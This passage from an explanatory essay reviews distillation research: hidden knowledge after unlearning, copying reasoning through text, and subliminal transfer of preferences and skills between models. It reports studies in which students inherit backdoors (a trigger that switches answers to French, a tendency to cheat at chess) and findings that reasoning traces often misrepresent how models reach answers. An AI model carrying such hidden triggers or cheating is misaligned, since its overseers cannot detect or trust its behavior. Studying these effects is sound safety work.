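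Different tests can also give conflicting results. Kaleem trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a person's birth city from a model's internal activity. On models unlearned with a common method called negative preference optimization, the probes did about as badly as on a model never taught the cities, which suggested that the knowledge was gone. But these models relearned the cities faster than a never-taught model. The probes had worked on the models with frozen layers, so they could detect some hidden knowledge but not whatever made relearning fast.

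*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models recovered more after training on sentences with a similar structure to the unwanted material than on sentences about the same topic, so a tester who picks sentences by topic alone could miss a latent capability. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes a measure of a model's internal activity, taken before relearning, that partly predicts how fast knowledge will return. Models with higher values tended to recover in fewer steps (correlation −0.70), but the measure did not predict which facts would come back.

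Kaleem, Chen and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi did not train fresh students on unlearned teachers, so their results neither replicate nor refute Lee and colleagues' finding about distillation. Their results are relevant to how to detect hidden knowledge.

### What counts as hidden

An ability can be absent from a teacher's answers and still affect the probabilities behind them. In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, soft targets for some memorized points carried information about the labels of others. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse requests that contained a hidden trigger. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary replies almost never learned to do the same, but one student trained on the probabilities refused 85.5% of triggered requests. Students can also acquire a teacher's traits from unrelated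 outputs, especially when both models start from the same weights, although *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that this is not required.

These exceptions matter for a more ambitious proposal in the blog post about Lee and colleagues' paper. The post suggests, speculatively by its own account, that distilling a model that behaves safely but hides unsafe tendencies might produce a safe student, because a student starting fresh would learn only the safe behavior the teacher shows. Lee and colleagues' teachers had been trained to give uninformative outputs on the text that would have revealed the hidden ability, and the transfer set included that text. A developer who doesn't know what a teacher is hiding cannot arrange either condition.

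## Experiments that copy reasoning through text alone

Lee and colleagues trained their students on the teachers' full probabilities. Owners of the most capable commercial models rarely release these probabilities, so a developer learning from such a model usually has only the text it writes. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, most people now use "distillation" to mean training on a stronger model's text.

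Each step of this training raises the student's logit for the token the teacher wrote, in proportion to one minus the probability the student had already given that token. A token the student gave a probability of 0.99 hardly changes the student, while the increase in the logit is 95 times as large for a token it gave a probability of 0.05.

Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, points out that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, so both kinds of training have the same objective. If the teacher gives option i a probability of pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, the loss averaged over many samples is

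−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = KL(p ‖ q) + H(p)

The entropy H(p) measures how spread out the teacher's probabilities are. It doesn't depend on the student, so any change to the student that lowers the average loss also brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

However, it takes many samples to convey this information. A hundred draws give an estimate of a probability of 0.7 to within about 0.05, and an option with a probability of one in a million takes about a million draws on average to appear. Long texts also rarely repeat the same context, so the student usually gets only one draw per context and has to learn from what similar contexts have in common.

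### Early imitations of ChatGPT

In 2023, several groups trained open models on ChatGPT's replies and reported that these models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this claim by training student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers who compared replies without knowing which model wrote them rated about 70% of the best students' replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

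On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the students did no better than their base models and sometimes worse, no matter how much ChatGPT text the researchers added. When asked to compare two machine learning algorithms, one student produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the students had copied ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy, and that raters without expertise or much time could miss the difference.

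Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of facts found in Wikipedia. Student models trained on these quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on the benchmark. Starting with a larger base model also helped far more than adding general conversations. Gudibande and colleagues argued that imitation data, a thousand times smaller than a pretraining set, could not make up for what a weak base model lacked.

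Factual knowledge is especially hard to copy this way because one answer gives little information about another, as with Behrens and Zdeborová's random labels. A method for solving equations applies to many problems, so a student might learn it from far fewer examples.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and six smaller students. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long reasoning trace before each answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a transfer set of 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion in all. Around 600,000 samples were reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. An intermediate version of the teacher wrote several solutions to each problem. DeepSeek kept the solutions with correct answers, except those with traces that were hard to read, such as ones that mixed languages. The other 200,000 samples covered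 tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.

The students were existing Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to predict this text. They went through it two or three times and had no further training. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt. AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong school students, MATH-500 has easier mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

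| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student from Llama, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student from Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student from Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student from Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
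| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within eight points of its teacher on AIME, with about a twentieth of the parameters. The smallest student beat GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of 2024 that does not write long traces, on both mathematics tests, but was far behind GPT-4o on science and programming.

DeepSeek also tested whether the teacher was necessary. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model without a teacher's solutions, using reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts by rewarding those that succeed. The training ran for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems.

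| Training of the same base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Teacher's text | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

A model of this size was therefore capable of more than it had learned from its own practice, much as Ba and Caruana had found with small networks.

The comparison is less informative about total compute, because the student benefited from the compute already spent on its teacher. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU hours on R1 and the experimental model that preceded it, of which only about 5,000 went into creating the training samples. Models can also score higher than 47.0% without someone else's model as a teacher. Microsoft AI (2026) reports 97.0% on the 2025 contest for MAI-Thinking-1, a much larger model that it trained without distilling from other companies' models.

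DeepSeek also removed wrong solutions from the transfer set, which gave the students information from an answer key that the teacher's raw output lacked. The experiment therefore shows how well a student can learn from a teacher's selected work, which may be better than the teacher's typical work.

### How much text, and from which teacher

Later experiments used far less text. *s1* (2025) selected 1,000 samples from a pool of 59,000, with traces from one of Google's reasoning models. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that training on this small set was enough to produce a strong reasoner.

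The s1 model also scored higher when it was allowed to write for longer, but this is poor evidence of what it learned from its teacher's traces. *s1* controlled the length by cutting the model off at a limit, or by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* found the same relation between length and score in models that had not trained on any teacher's traces. Most or all of the relation came from the limit, since a model that has to stop early loses answers it would otherwise have reached. The s1 model's overall performance is still impressive for 1,000 examples.

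Choosing a teacher is difficult because a stronger model doesn't always produce better students. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared several teachers using the same text-generation settings. Students of QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, outperformed students of DeepSeek-R1 by 1.9% on programming and 2.6% on mathematics. Yet DeepSeek-R1 itself beat QwQ-32B by 9% on one programming benchmark and by 23% on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions.

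*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) gives further evidence of this, although the study had a different purpose. Students were trained on traces from gpt-oss-120B and from Qwen3.5-397B, which has more than three times as many parameters. The two teachers solved about the same number of the training questions. In seven comparisons of students trained the same way, the smaller teacher's student scored higher in six and tied in the seventh, with an average advantage of about three percentage points.

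Length may explain part of this advantage. The smaller teacher's traces were about half as long as the larger teacher's. Students of the larger teacher learned to write at length, and some failed to answer as many as 15% of the test questions because they reached the 8,192-token limit first.

A teacher's own score seems to be a poor guide to how much a student will gain from it. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the leading open projects have had great trouble switching to the strongest available teachers, and that the best teacher is often a surprising, smaller model. Lu and Liu's largest teacher did not produce their best student either, even though their students learned from the teachers' probabilities.

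Developers also use model-written text earlier in training, where it is harder to separate from everything else a model learns. Lambert sees no useful distinction between training on teachers' solutions and midtraining, a stage after general pretraining that adds text on subjects such as programming. Much of the work is having a model clean up or rewrite existing documents. Interconnects reports that the team behind Olmo 3, an open model, used millions of GPU hours to produce synthetic data.

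A "base" model may therefore already have learned from other models' reasoning. To check for this, DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from August 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version, so it had improved without having seen reasoning models' traces. This check doesn't cover the distilled students, most of which started from newer models.

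### Learning without the teacher's probabilities

One reasonable objection is that text alone seems insufficient to copy a complicated ability, because a student that never receives soft targets misses much of the information in its teacher's outputs.

Golowich and colleagues' guarantee depends on logits, and random samples of text are not enough for it, so the objection holds in the worst case, where a learner must be able to copy any model of a given kind. But the students in DeepSeek's experiments had already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics and code, and needed to learn only what their teacher did differently.

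Griot and colleagues' results show how much the starting model matters. They trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on the same teacher's traces. The Qwen student answered 86.2% of the test questions correctly and the Llama student 65.7%. Because the students were nearly the same size and trained on the same traces, most of the 20-point difference must have come from what they had learned before this training. The Qwen model reached 78.1% when its training examples contained only final answers.

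A thousand examples are also too few to contain most of the mathematics that a contest requires. They can teach a student to work through a problem at length, try another approach when one fails and check the result. The student may have encountered these habits in pretraining without applying them reliably. If so, the *s1* traces mostly taught it to use knowledge it already had.

That can't be the whole explanation. Baek and Tegmark found features for self-correction in distilled reasoning models that were missing from the base models, which suggests that training on traces can add something new. DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens could also contain many more new methods than a thousand examples could. A model can even learn from text without any earlier training, at least on a narrow task. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained transformers from random weights on the written steps of a formal solver,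 and they solved problems much better than models trained on solutions alone. The solver was a program that people had written, though, so the result doesn't show that text can transfer a neural network's abilities.

Claim (a), that people can copy a capability without understanding how the teacher encodes it, therefore still holds when the student sees only the teacher's text and not its probabilities. These experiments support the claim less directly than the missing-3 experiment does, because the student in that experiment could learn what a 3 looks like only from its teacher. A distilled reasoning model gets part of its ability from its teacher and a large part from its own pretraining, though neither kind of training required anyone to understand the encoding it produced.

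### Grading the student's own attempts

A student that trains on its teacher's solutions sees only the situations its teacher gets into. When it works alone, an early mistake can lead to a situation its training didn't cover, where it is more likely to make another. Lu compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a beginner ends up in. Reinforcement learning is more like playing without a coach. The player learns from positions it reaches itself, but can't tell from the final result which moves were bad.

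On-policy distillation, the method Yu and colleagues studied, avoids both problems, because the teacher grades every token the student writes. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two models in the ordinary formula:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The student samples its tokens from q, so log(q / p) for each token it writes estimates this sum. Suppose the student writes a minus sign that it gave a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives the minus sign a probability of only 0.01, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the penalty is about −0.2, and training makes the token a little more likely. A mistake in the middle of a page of algebra therefore gets a large penalty at the point where it occurs.

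Alibaba's "Qwen3 Technical Report" gives a score of 74.4% on AIME 2024 for a student trained on-policy, compared with 55.0% for one trained only on text its teachers had written. The on-policy training took about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning needed.

TechTalks' *How Cursor's Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) nevertheless calls the method extremely expensive. Both descriptions can be right, because the cost depends on the teacher. A developer can collect a teacher's solutions once and reuse them for many students, but in on-policy distillation the teacher must read new attempts throughout training. With a very large teacher, that soon becomes the main expense. Cursor avoided this expense for its coding model, Composer 2.5, by using self-distillation, which trains a model to match its own probabilities on a corrected version of its work.

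On-policy distillation is also hard to use on a commercial model because it requires the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, which text alone doesn't provide. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* replaces these probabilities with a score from a discriminator, a separate model trained to distinguish the student's replies from the teacher's. The student then trains to write replies that the discriminator classifies as the teacher's. This needs only text from the teacher, but the discriminator scores each reply as a whole, so the student loses the token-by-token signal that made on-policy distillation attractive.

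Reinforcement learning also limits how much a developer can gain from another company's model, because the student must learn from its own attempts rather than from text another model wrote. Lambert expects teachers' solutions to matter less as developers get more of a model's final performance from reinforcement learning. He thinks these solutions are now mainly useful for getting a model started in a new field.

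### Shortening the trace

Griot and colleagues shortened traces to investigate which part of the teacher's text helps a student that may already know most of the mathematics. They collected about 283,000 correct solutions from each teacher and had two other models rewrite them, with instructions to keep the essential steps, the key insights and the answer. For the Qwen teacher, one model reduced the traces to 14% of their original length on average and the other to 9%.

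The table shows the percentage of test questions that the Qwen teacher's students answered correctly. The researchers trained these students with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Student | Full traces | Shortened to 14% | Shortened to 9% | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.8 billion parameters | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 39.0 |
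| Llama, 8 billion | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 78.1 |

Full traces gave the best result for every student and both teachers. But a seventh of the text was enough to give the smallest student 84% of the improvement that full traces gave over training on answers alone, the Llama student 45%, and the largest student 60%. Much of a long trace seems to help the student only a little.

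Students trained on shorter traces also process fewer tokens, which could lower their scores whatever the traces contain. Griot and colleagues therefore added a control that cut the original traces to the length of the shortest rewritten ones. For the smallest student in the table and for Llama, the truncated traces worked substantially worse than rewritten ones of the same length, so content mattered for these weaker students. The larger students did about equally well with either. But the rewriting models may have added some reasoning of their own, since they received the question and the answer along with the trace.

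Two AI companies have run similar tests, because they show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes the company's efforts to stop others from copying its Claude models. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the tests, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs. A student trained on summaries scored 71.8%, which means it failed about 44% more tasks.

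OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, also says it is important to protect exact traces. O’Shei (2026) describes the experiment behind this in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks, then gave them a small amount of reinforcement learning. Even after this extra training, students that had learned from exact traces did better than those that had learned from summaries.

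Both companies have a commercial reason to find that their hidden reasoning is valuable, but Griot and colleagues found the same ordering with open models. The tests measure what a full trace adds to a summary, but not how much of the 80.4% came from the teacher. That would require the same student's score before it was trained on any of Claude's text. The 71.8% also suggests that hiding the original reasoning blocks only part of what a student can learn.

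### Damaging the trace

Shortened traces still make sense, but other researchers deliberately damaged traces to test whether a student model can still learn from incorrect or even irrelevant reasoning.

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) trained students on 4,618 correct traces and on altered versions of them. Changing the content within individual steps did relatively little harm, but deleting steps, shuffling them or replacing them with steps from solutions to different problems did far more. As more steps were deleted, accuracy fell until the student was no better than its base model. Long replies full of typical reasoning words were not enough to teach the skill unless the steps also followed one another sensibly.

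*Beyond Semantics* reports that models trained on reasoning traces unrelated to the accompanying problems solved about as many problems as models trained on correct traces. They did better on kinds of problems that differed from those in training.

These findings can be reconciled. A trace taken whole from another problem has the wrong content but keeps its steps in order, whereas shuffling destroys that order. Students might learn mainly to write ordered steps before answering. The extra tokens let a model do more computation, whether or not the words describe what it is computing.

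A later experiment shows the limits of this explanation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used artificial school mathematics problems, for which a program can check every step. On problems with 15 operations, a model trained on traces with 30% of their sentences shuffled scored 75%, while one trained without traces scored 25%. But on problems that required longer reasoning than those in training, models trained on clean traces did far better than models trained on heavily shuffled traces or on traces swapped between problems.

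This conflicts with *Beyond Semantics*, where irrelevant traces had an advantage. The two results could both be correct, because the papers used different tasks and longer problems are only one way for a test to differ from training. The form of a trace probably accounts for much of the improvement on familiar problems, and its content probably matters more when the student has to extend a method.

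In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models that had to extract the answer from a finished trace relied mostly on its numbers and stated answer. Removing all the ordinary language lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points, and they still reached 83% with the remaining lines in arbitrary order. Order mattered much less here than in the experiments with deleted and shuffled steps, probably because finding an answer in a completed solution is easier than learning to produce one.

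### Is a readable trace an understood encoding?

People can read a reasoning trace, but they can't usefully read a teacher's weights. Another objection is therefore that people may understand the ability DeepSeek's students acquired, because the teacher wrote out its method in words they can follow.

People can understand many of the individual solutions. One of DeepSeek's training samples is about when √(n⁴ + 289) is a whole number. The trace sets that number equal to m, rewrites the equation as (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289 and tries the possible factors, which gives n = 12 and m = 145. Any competent mathematics student could check it. DeepSeek also relied on people's understanding of mathematics when it selected solutions by their answers, and on their sense of good writing when it discarded the unreadable ones. Griot and colleagues' rewritten traces worked well partly because the instruction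 "essential steps" refers to something in the text.

But a reasoning trace is an output, and understanding how a model encodes an ability means being able to describe the encoding well enough to predict or rebuild the model's behavior. A trace that shows how to factor 289 doesn't explain how the teacher recognizes that factoring will help, or how the student learns to do the same on a problem it has never seen. If the written steps described the encoding that well, the model's answers should depend on them in the way a reader would expect.

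The steps a model writes often don't explain how it reaches its answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, models trained on irrelevant traces solved problems even though nothing in those traces explained how. Models trained on entirely correct traces sometimes reached a correct solution through invalid steps, and reinforcement learning made their solutions more accurate without making their steps more valid.

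*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that 0.5% of correct answers to problems with 15 operations came with an invalid trace. For problems with 23 operations, the share was 31.6%, and half of those invalid traces passed every check of their form and arithmetic, although they were not valid solutions to the problem. The paper concludes that traces are observations of a model's behavior and do not directly measure the reasoning inside it.

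These models were trained on narrow, artificial tasks, and larger models may depend more closely on what they write. The paper's experiments did not test whether the traces caused the answers, and the paper acknowledges that reading imperfect traces can still help people monitor a model. The advantage of clean traces on longer problems is also hard to explain unless their legible content helped the models solve them.

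The objection is partly right about what passes from teacher to student. Reasoning traces contain methods that people understand, and students appear to learn some of them as methods. Students also learn something from traces that make no sense, and reading either kind of trace doesn't reveal how the teacher or the student encodes the skill. Distilled reasoning models therefore support claim (a), but they can't show whether a capability could pass between models without any intelligible description of it. Testing that would require a teacher whose text is unrelated to what the student learns from it.

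## Experiments in which unrelated text carries a trait or a skill

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model, the teacher, can pass a preference to another, the student, through text unrelated to that preference. They called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every input, telling it that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that might refer to owls, then trained another copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. This student developed a preference for owls. Code and reasoning traces could also carry preferences.

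People can't find anything about owls in the numbers, so training on them is a better test than training on ordinary reasoning traces of whether something can pass between models without a description people can understand.

The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to name an animal they loved. The original model named a cat in 8% of its answers, and students of a cat-loving teacher did so in 42%. Students of a teacher instructed to hate cats named a cat in 39%, so they had learned the topic but mostly not the attitude. The attitude mattered more for the color crimson, which students named as their favorite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and in 3% if their teacher hated it.

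Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated that experiment with networks that have 13 logits, ten for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the first ten. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's three meaningless logits on images of random noise. It never saw a digit, a label or the teacher's probability for any digit. Across 100 runs, the students classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Individual results ranged from 26% to 76%.

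The student can learn something this way because both sets of logits are computed from the same hidden layers. Training it to match the three spare logits changes those layers, which also changes the ten digit logits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) adds that a few spare logits respond to only a few of the ways the hidden activity can vary, which weakens the signal.

### Why a shared starting point helps

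Cloud and colleagues proved that the first step of such training cannot lead the student away from a teacher that is close to it. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a short version of the argument. Let θ be the student's weights and θ + d the teacher's, where d is small. For any input, the teacher's logits then differ from the student's by approximately

Jd

where J is a table of how much each logit changes when each weight increases slightly. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the logits changes the student's weights by

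η JᵀJd

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To find out whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by d number by number and add up the products:

d · (η JᵀJd) = η ‖Jd‖²

The right-hand side is a positive number times a sum of squares, so it is never negative for any input. If the student trains on the KL divergence instead, the sum of squares becomes a variance, which is also never negative.

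Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. The student's weights are (1, 1) and the teacher's are (1.3, 0.9), so the difference d is (0.3, −0.1). For the input (1, 2), the student's output is 3 and the teacher's is 3.1. To close the gap of 0.1, the student changes its weights in the direction 0.1 × (1, 2) = (0.1, 0.2). The dot product of this direction with d is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.01, which is the square of the gap. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but a small enough step in this direction still brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's overall.

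For the input (1, 3), both models output 4, so the product is zero and the student learns nothing. A shared starting point therefore helps only if the teacher's changes affect its output on the training inputs.

The same argument applies to traits as well as weights. If the teacher acquired a trait in one small training step, d is the direction that lowers the loss on that trait fastest. Any small step the student takes that has a positive dot product with d then lowers the student's loss on the trait too, even if the student is training on noise or lists of numbers.

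If the student and teacher start from different weights, d includes every difference between the two models, and the approximation Jd is no longer accurate. Changing the weights in a way that makes one network favor owls might do something unrelated in a network with different internal coordinates. A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher already has nearly the same coordinates.

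### From one step to many

Zhang and Chen stress that the proof covers only the first step. Each later step starts from different weights, where J is different, and many changes of weights can produce nearly the same outputs. A student's outputs can therefore keep getting closer to its teacher's while its weights change in ways unrelated to the trait. In their digit experiments, students improved as training moved the teacher's weights farther from the starting point, then got worse when the weights moved too far.

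At every step of a training run, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would best match the spare logits with the direction that would best improve digit classification. The two agreed slightly on about 78% of steps. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the average was 0.0075. When the researchers removed the shared part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare logits as well as before.

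The student's skill therefore built up from many tiny changes. This result is weaker evidence for the one-step theory, because removing every change that improves digit classification would block gradual learning of digits whatever its cause. Removing these changes also isn't a practical defense, because a developer would have to know which trait to remove and have examples of it.

In a test where the training inputs revealed less, Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to classify digits correctly but confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing. The student started from the weights the teacher had before learning this mistake, and was trained only on the teacher's digit logits for images of digits. In a small plain network, the student made the mistake about 41% as often as the teacher. In two small convolutional networks, a common design for images, it almost never made the mistake.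 In simulated quantum networks, the paper's main subject, it made the mistake about 95% as often as the teacher. So even with a shared starting point, transfer depends on how much learning one task changes the network's outputs on another.

### A skill in unrelated words

A preference for owls is limited evidence about capabilities, because the original model has already learned about owls and one sentence in a prompt can make it favor them. In October 2026, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues reported in *Beyond Owls* that they had transferred a skill the student did not already have.

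The experiment used a small network with 420 random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. The network was new, so its function could not have appeared in any model's training data. Learning it was hard even for the teacher, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which trained on 50,000 worked examples.

The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of short word lists and 10,000 answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers discarded any text that contained a digit or a word from the task's instructions. They also removed digits, number words and similar tokens from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. They then trained the student, another copy of the same Qwen model, to match the teacher's probabilities for the remaining tokens.

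The table shows how much of the variation in the small network's outputs each method predicted. A score of 1 is perfect, and a method that always predicts the average output scores 0.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 0.38 |
| Best weighted sum of the four inputs | 0.27 |
| Student trained on the teacher's text alone | 0.00 |

The weighted sum is a demanding comparison because the researchers fitted it to examples of the task, and the student had seen none. Before training, only 3 of the Qwen model's 3,000 answers consisted of four whole numbers, but all of the student's answers did.

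Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other random networks and got weaker results, with students scoring 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the best weighted sums. These students clearly learned something about the functions, but there is less evidence that they learned the parts a weighted sum can't capture.

No prompt the researchers tried could bring out this skill in the original model. When given a description of the network's design, the model did much worse than if it had always answered with the average. When given 128 worked examples, it did slightly worse than that baseline. The student had therefore gained an ability that its teacher's text did not describe and that prompting had not drawn out of the original model.

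Training on text alone strengthened an ability the student already had. The original model counted the letters in a list of words correctly 27% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to do this with 95% accuracy and collected 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers reached 60% when the researchers trained only the attention layers in both teacher and student, and 44% when they trained all layers. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 27%.

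Teachers can also pass on a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a trigger. In one experiment, teachers answered in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Students trained only on the teachers' lists of numbers answered in French for roughly a quarter of prompts with female names, including names new to them, and never did so without a female name. Training on text alone also worked, but took 50 times as much data. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess. Students trained only on its probabilities for lists of numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

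The French teachers' triggers left traces in their other outputs, unlike the 64-bit trigger in the theoretical example. Learning the rule apparently changed weights that the teachers also used when writing numbers, and a student with the same starting weights could pick up the difference.

### Which tokens carry the signal

The one-step argument doesn't show which parts of the text matter. Zur and colleagues proposed that a model's last layer entangles unrelated tokens. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so some of the vectors that produce the tokens' logits overlap. Amjith and colleagues describe an example in which raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", and a prompt containing "087" can make the model favor owls. A teacher that favors owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would come to favor owls.

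*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tests this by replacing a token's output vector with others that overlap more or less with its neighbors. A vector with no overlap passed on nothing, and the effect grew with the overlap. In the standard experiment with lists of numbers, however, entanglement was only a secondary cause. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) also warns that different kinds of evidence for a link are not equivalent. For example, the probabilities of "owl" and a number can rise together even if their output vectors don't point in similar directions.

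Schrodi and colleagues excluded entangled tokens from the training data and found that preferences still passed to students. They attributed the effect to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions where teachers with different preferences would produce different next tokens. For example, a teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats might both continue a list with 412 and 87, but then the first would write 530 and the second 611. Only the third number distinguishes the two teachers' lists. Leaving such positions out of the loss removed most of the transfer.

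Order also seems to matter in some models but not others. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests that the signal lies in sequences. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* describes an experiment that replaced every number with a random draw, matching only how often the teacher used each number. These artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters.

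### A steering vector in the student

To explain how training on numbers can give a student model a preference for owls, Blank and colleagues proposed in June 2026 that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behavior when added to its internal activity.

The researchers first measured the average change that the system prompt caused in the teacher's activity, which they called the teacher's vector. When they removed this vector while the teacher was writing numbers, the numbers no longer passed on the preference. Numbers from a model with the vector but no system prompt did pass it on. Training on the numbers shifted the student's activity in a similar direction. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's new preference, and adding the shift to a model that had not been trained on the numbers produced the preference.

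On this account, a steering vector makes the model talk about owls when animals come up, and also changes its choice of numbers in ways peculiar to that model. A filter removes text about owls but leaves the peculiar number choices. The student learns the vector that best explains those choices, so it also picks up the vector's other effects.

The account also predicts which preferences will pass to a student. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that the preference for an animal tended to pass on better the more that animal's vector changed the original model's answers (correlation 0.75). Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect did not pass on at all. In this experiment, partial knowledge of a model's encoding predicted what distillation would copy. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that in Pythia, a measure of this kind added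 nothing to predictions based on the strength of the teacher's own preference.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared the accounts on families of 30 related traits, such as colors. It measured how much each teacher's numbers raised the student's probability of naming every trait in the family. In 75% of cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that liked emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". A measure based on steering vectors predicted this pattern with moderate to strong correlations, from 0.35 to 0.81 in 12 settings. A measure based on entangled tokens did much worse, with correlations from −0.13 to 0.44.

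Steering vectors explain skills less well. Dubiński and colleagues trained one directly on examples of the random-network task, and it scored 0.39, about the same as their student. When they added 0.5 to every input, so that the values fell between the whole numbers in the training examples, the vector's score dropped to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. On letter counting, the best vector reached 49%, compared with 60% for the better student. The student had therefore learned something that a single vector in one layer does not reproduce, although vectors in several layers might.

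These accounts are partly compatible. A student could learn a steering vector from the training signal that divergence tokens supply, and entangled tokens could be one way that vector affects the numbers a teacher generates.

The effect may also depend partly on how researchers train the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the effect as noisy and highly dependent on context, and reports it in only some open models. Most experiments use LoRA, and Blank and colleagues saw no transfer of preferences when they trained all of a model's weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer in a small Pythia model without LoRA, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

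### Students with different starting points

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result for letter counting when they trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano on the Qwen teacher's answers. Its accuracy was 9.8% before training and 9.5% after. Nemotron could learn the task, because direct training raised its accuracy to 81%.

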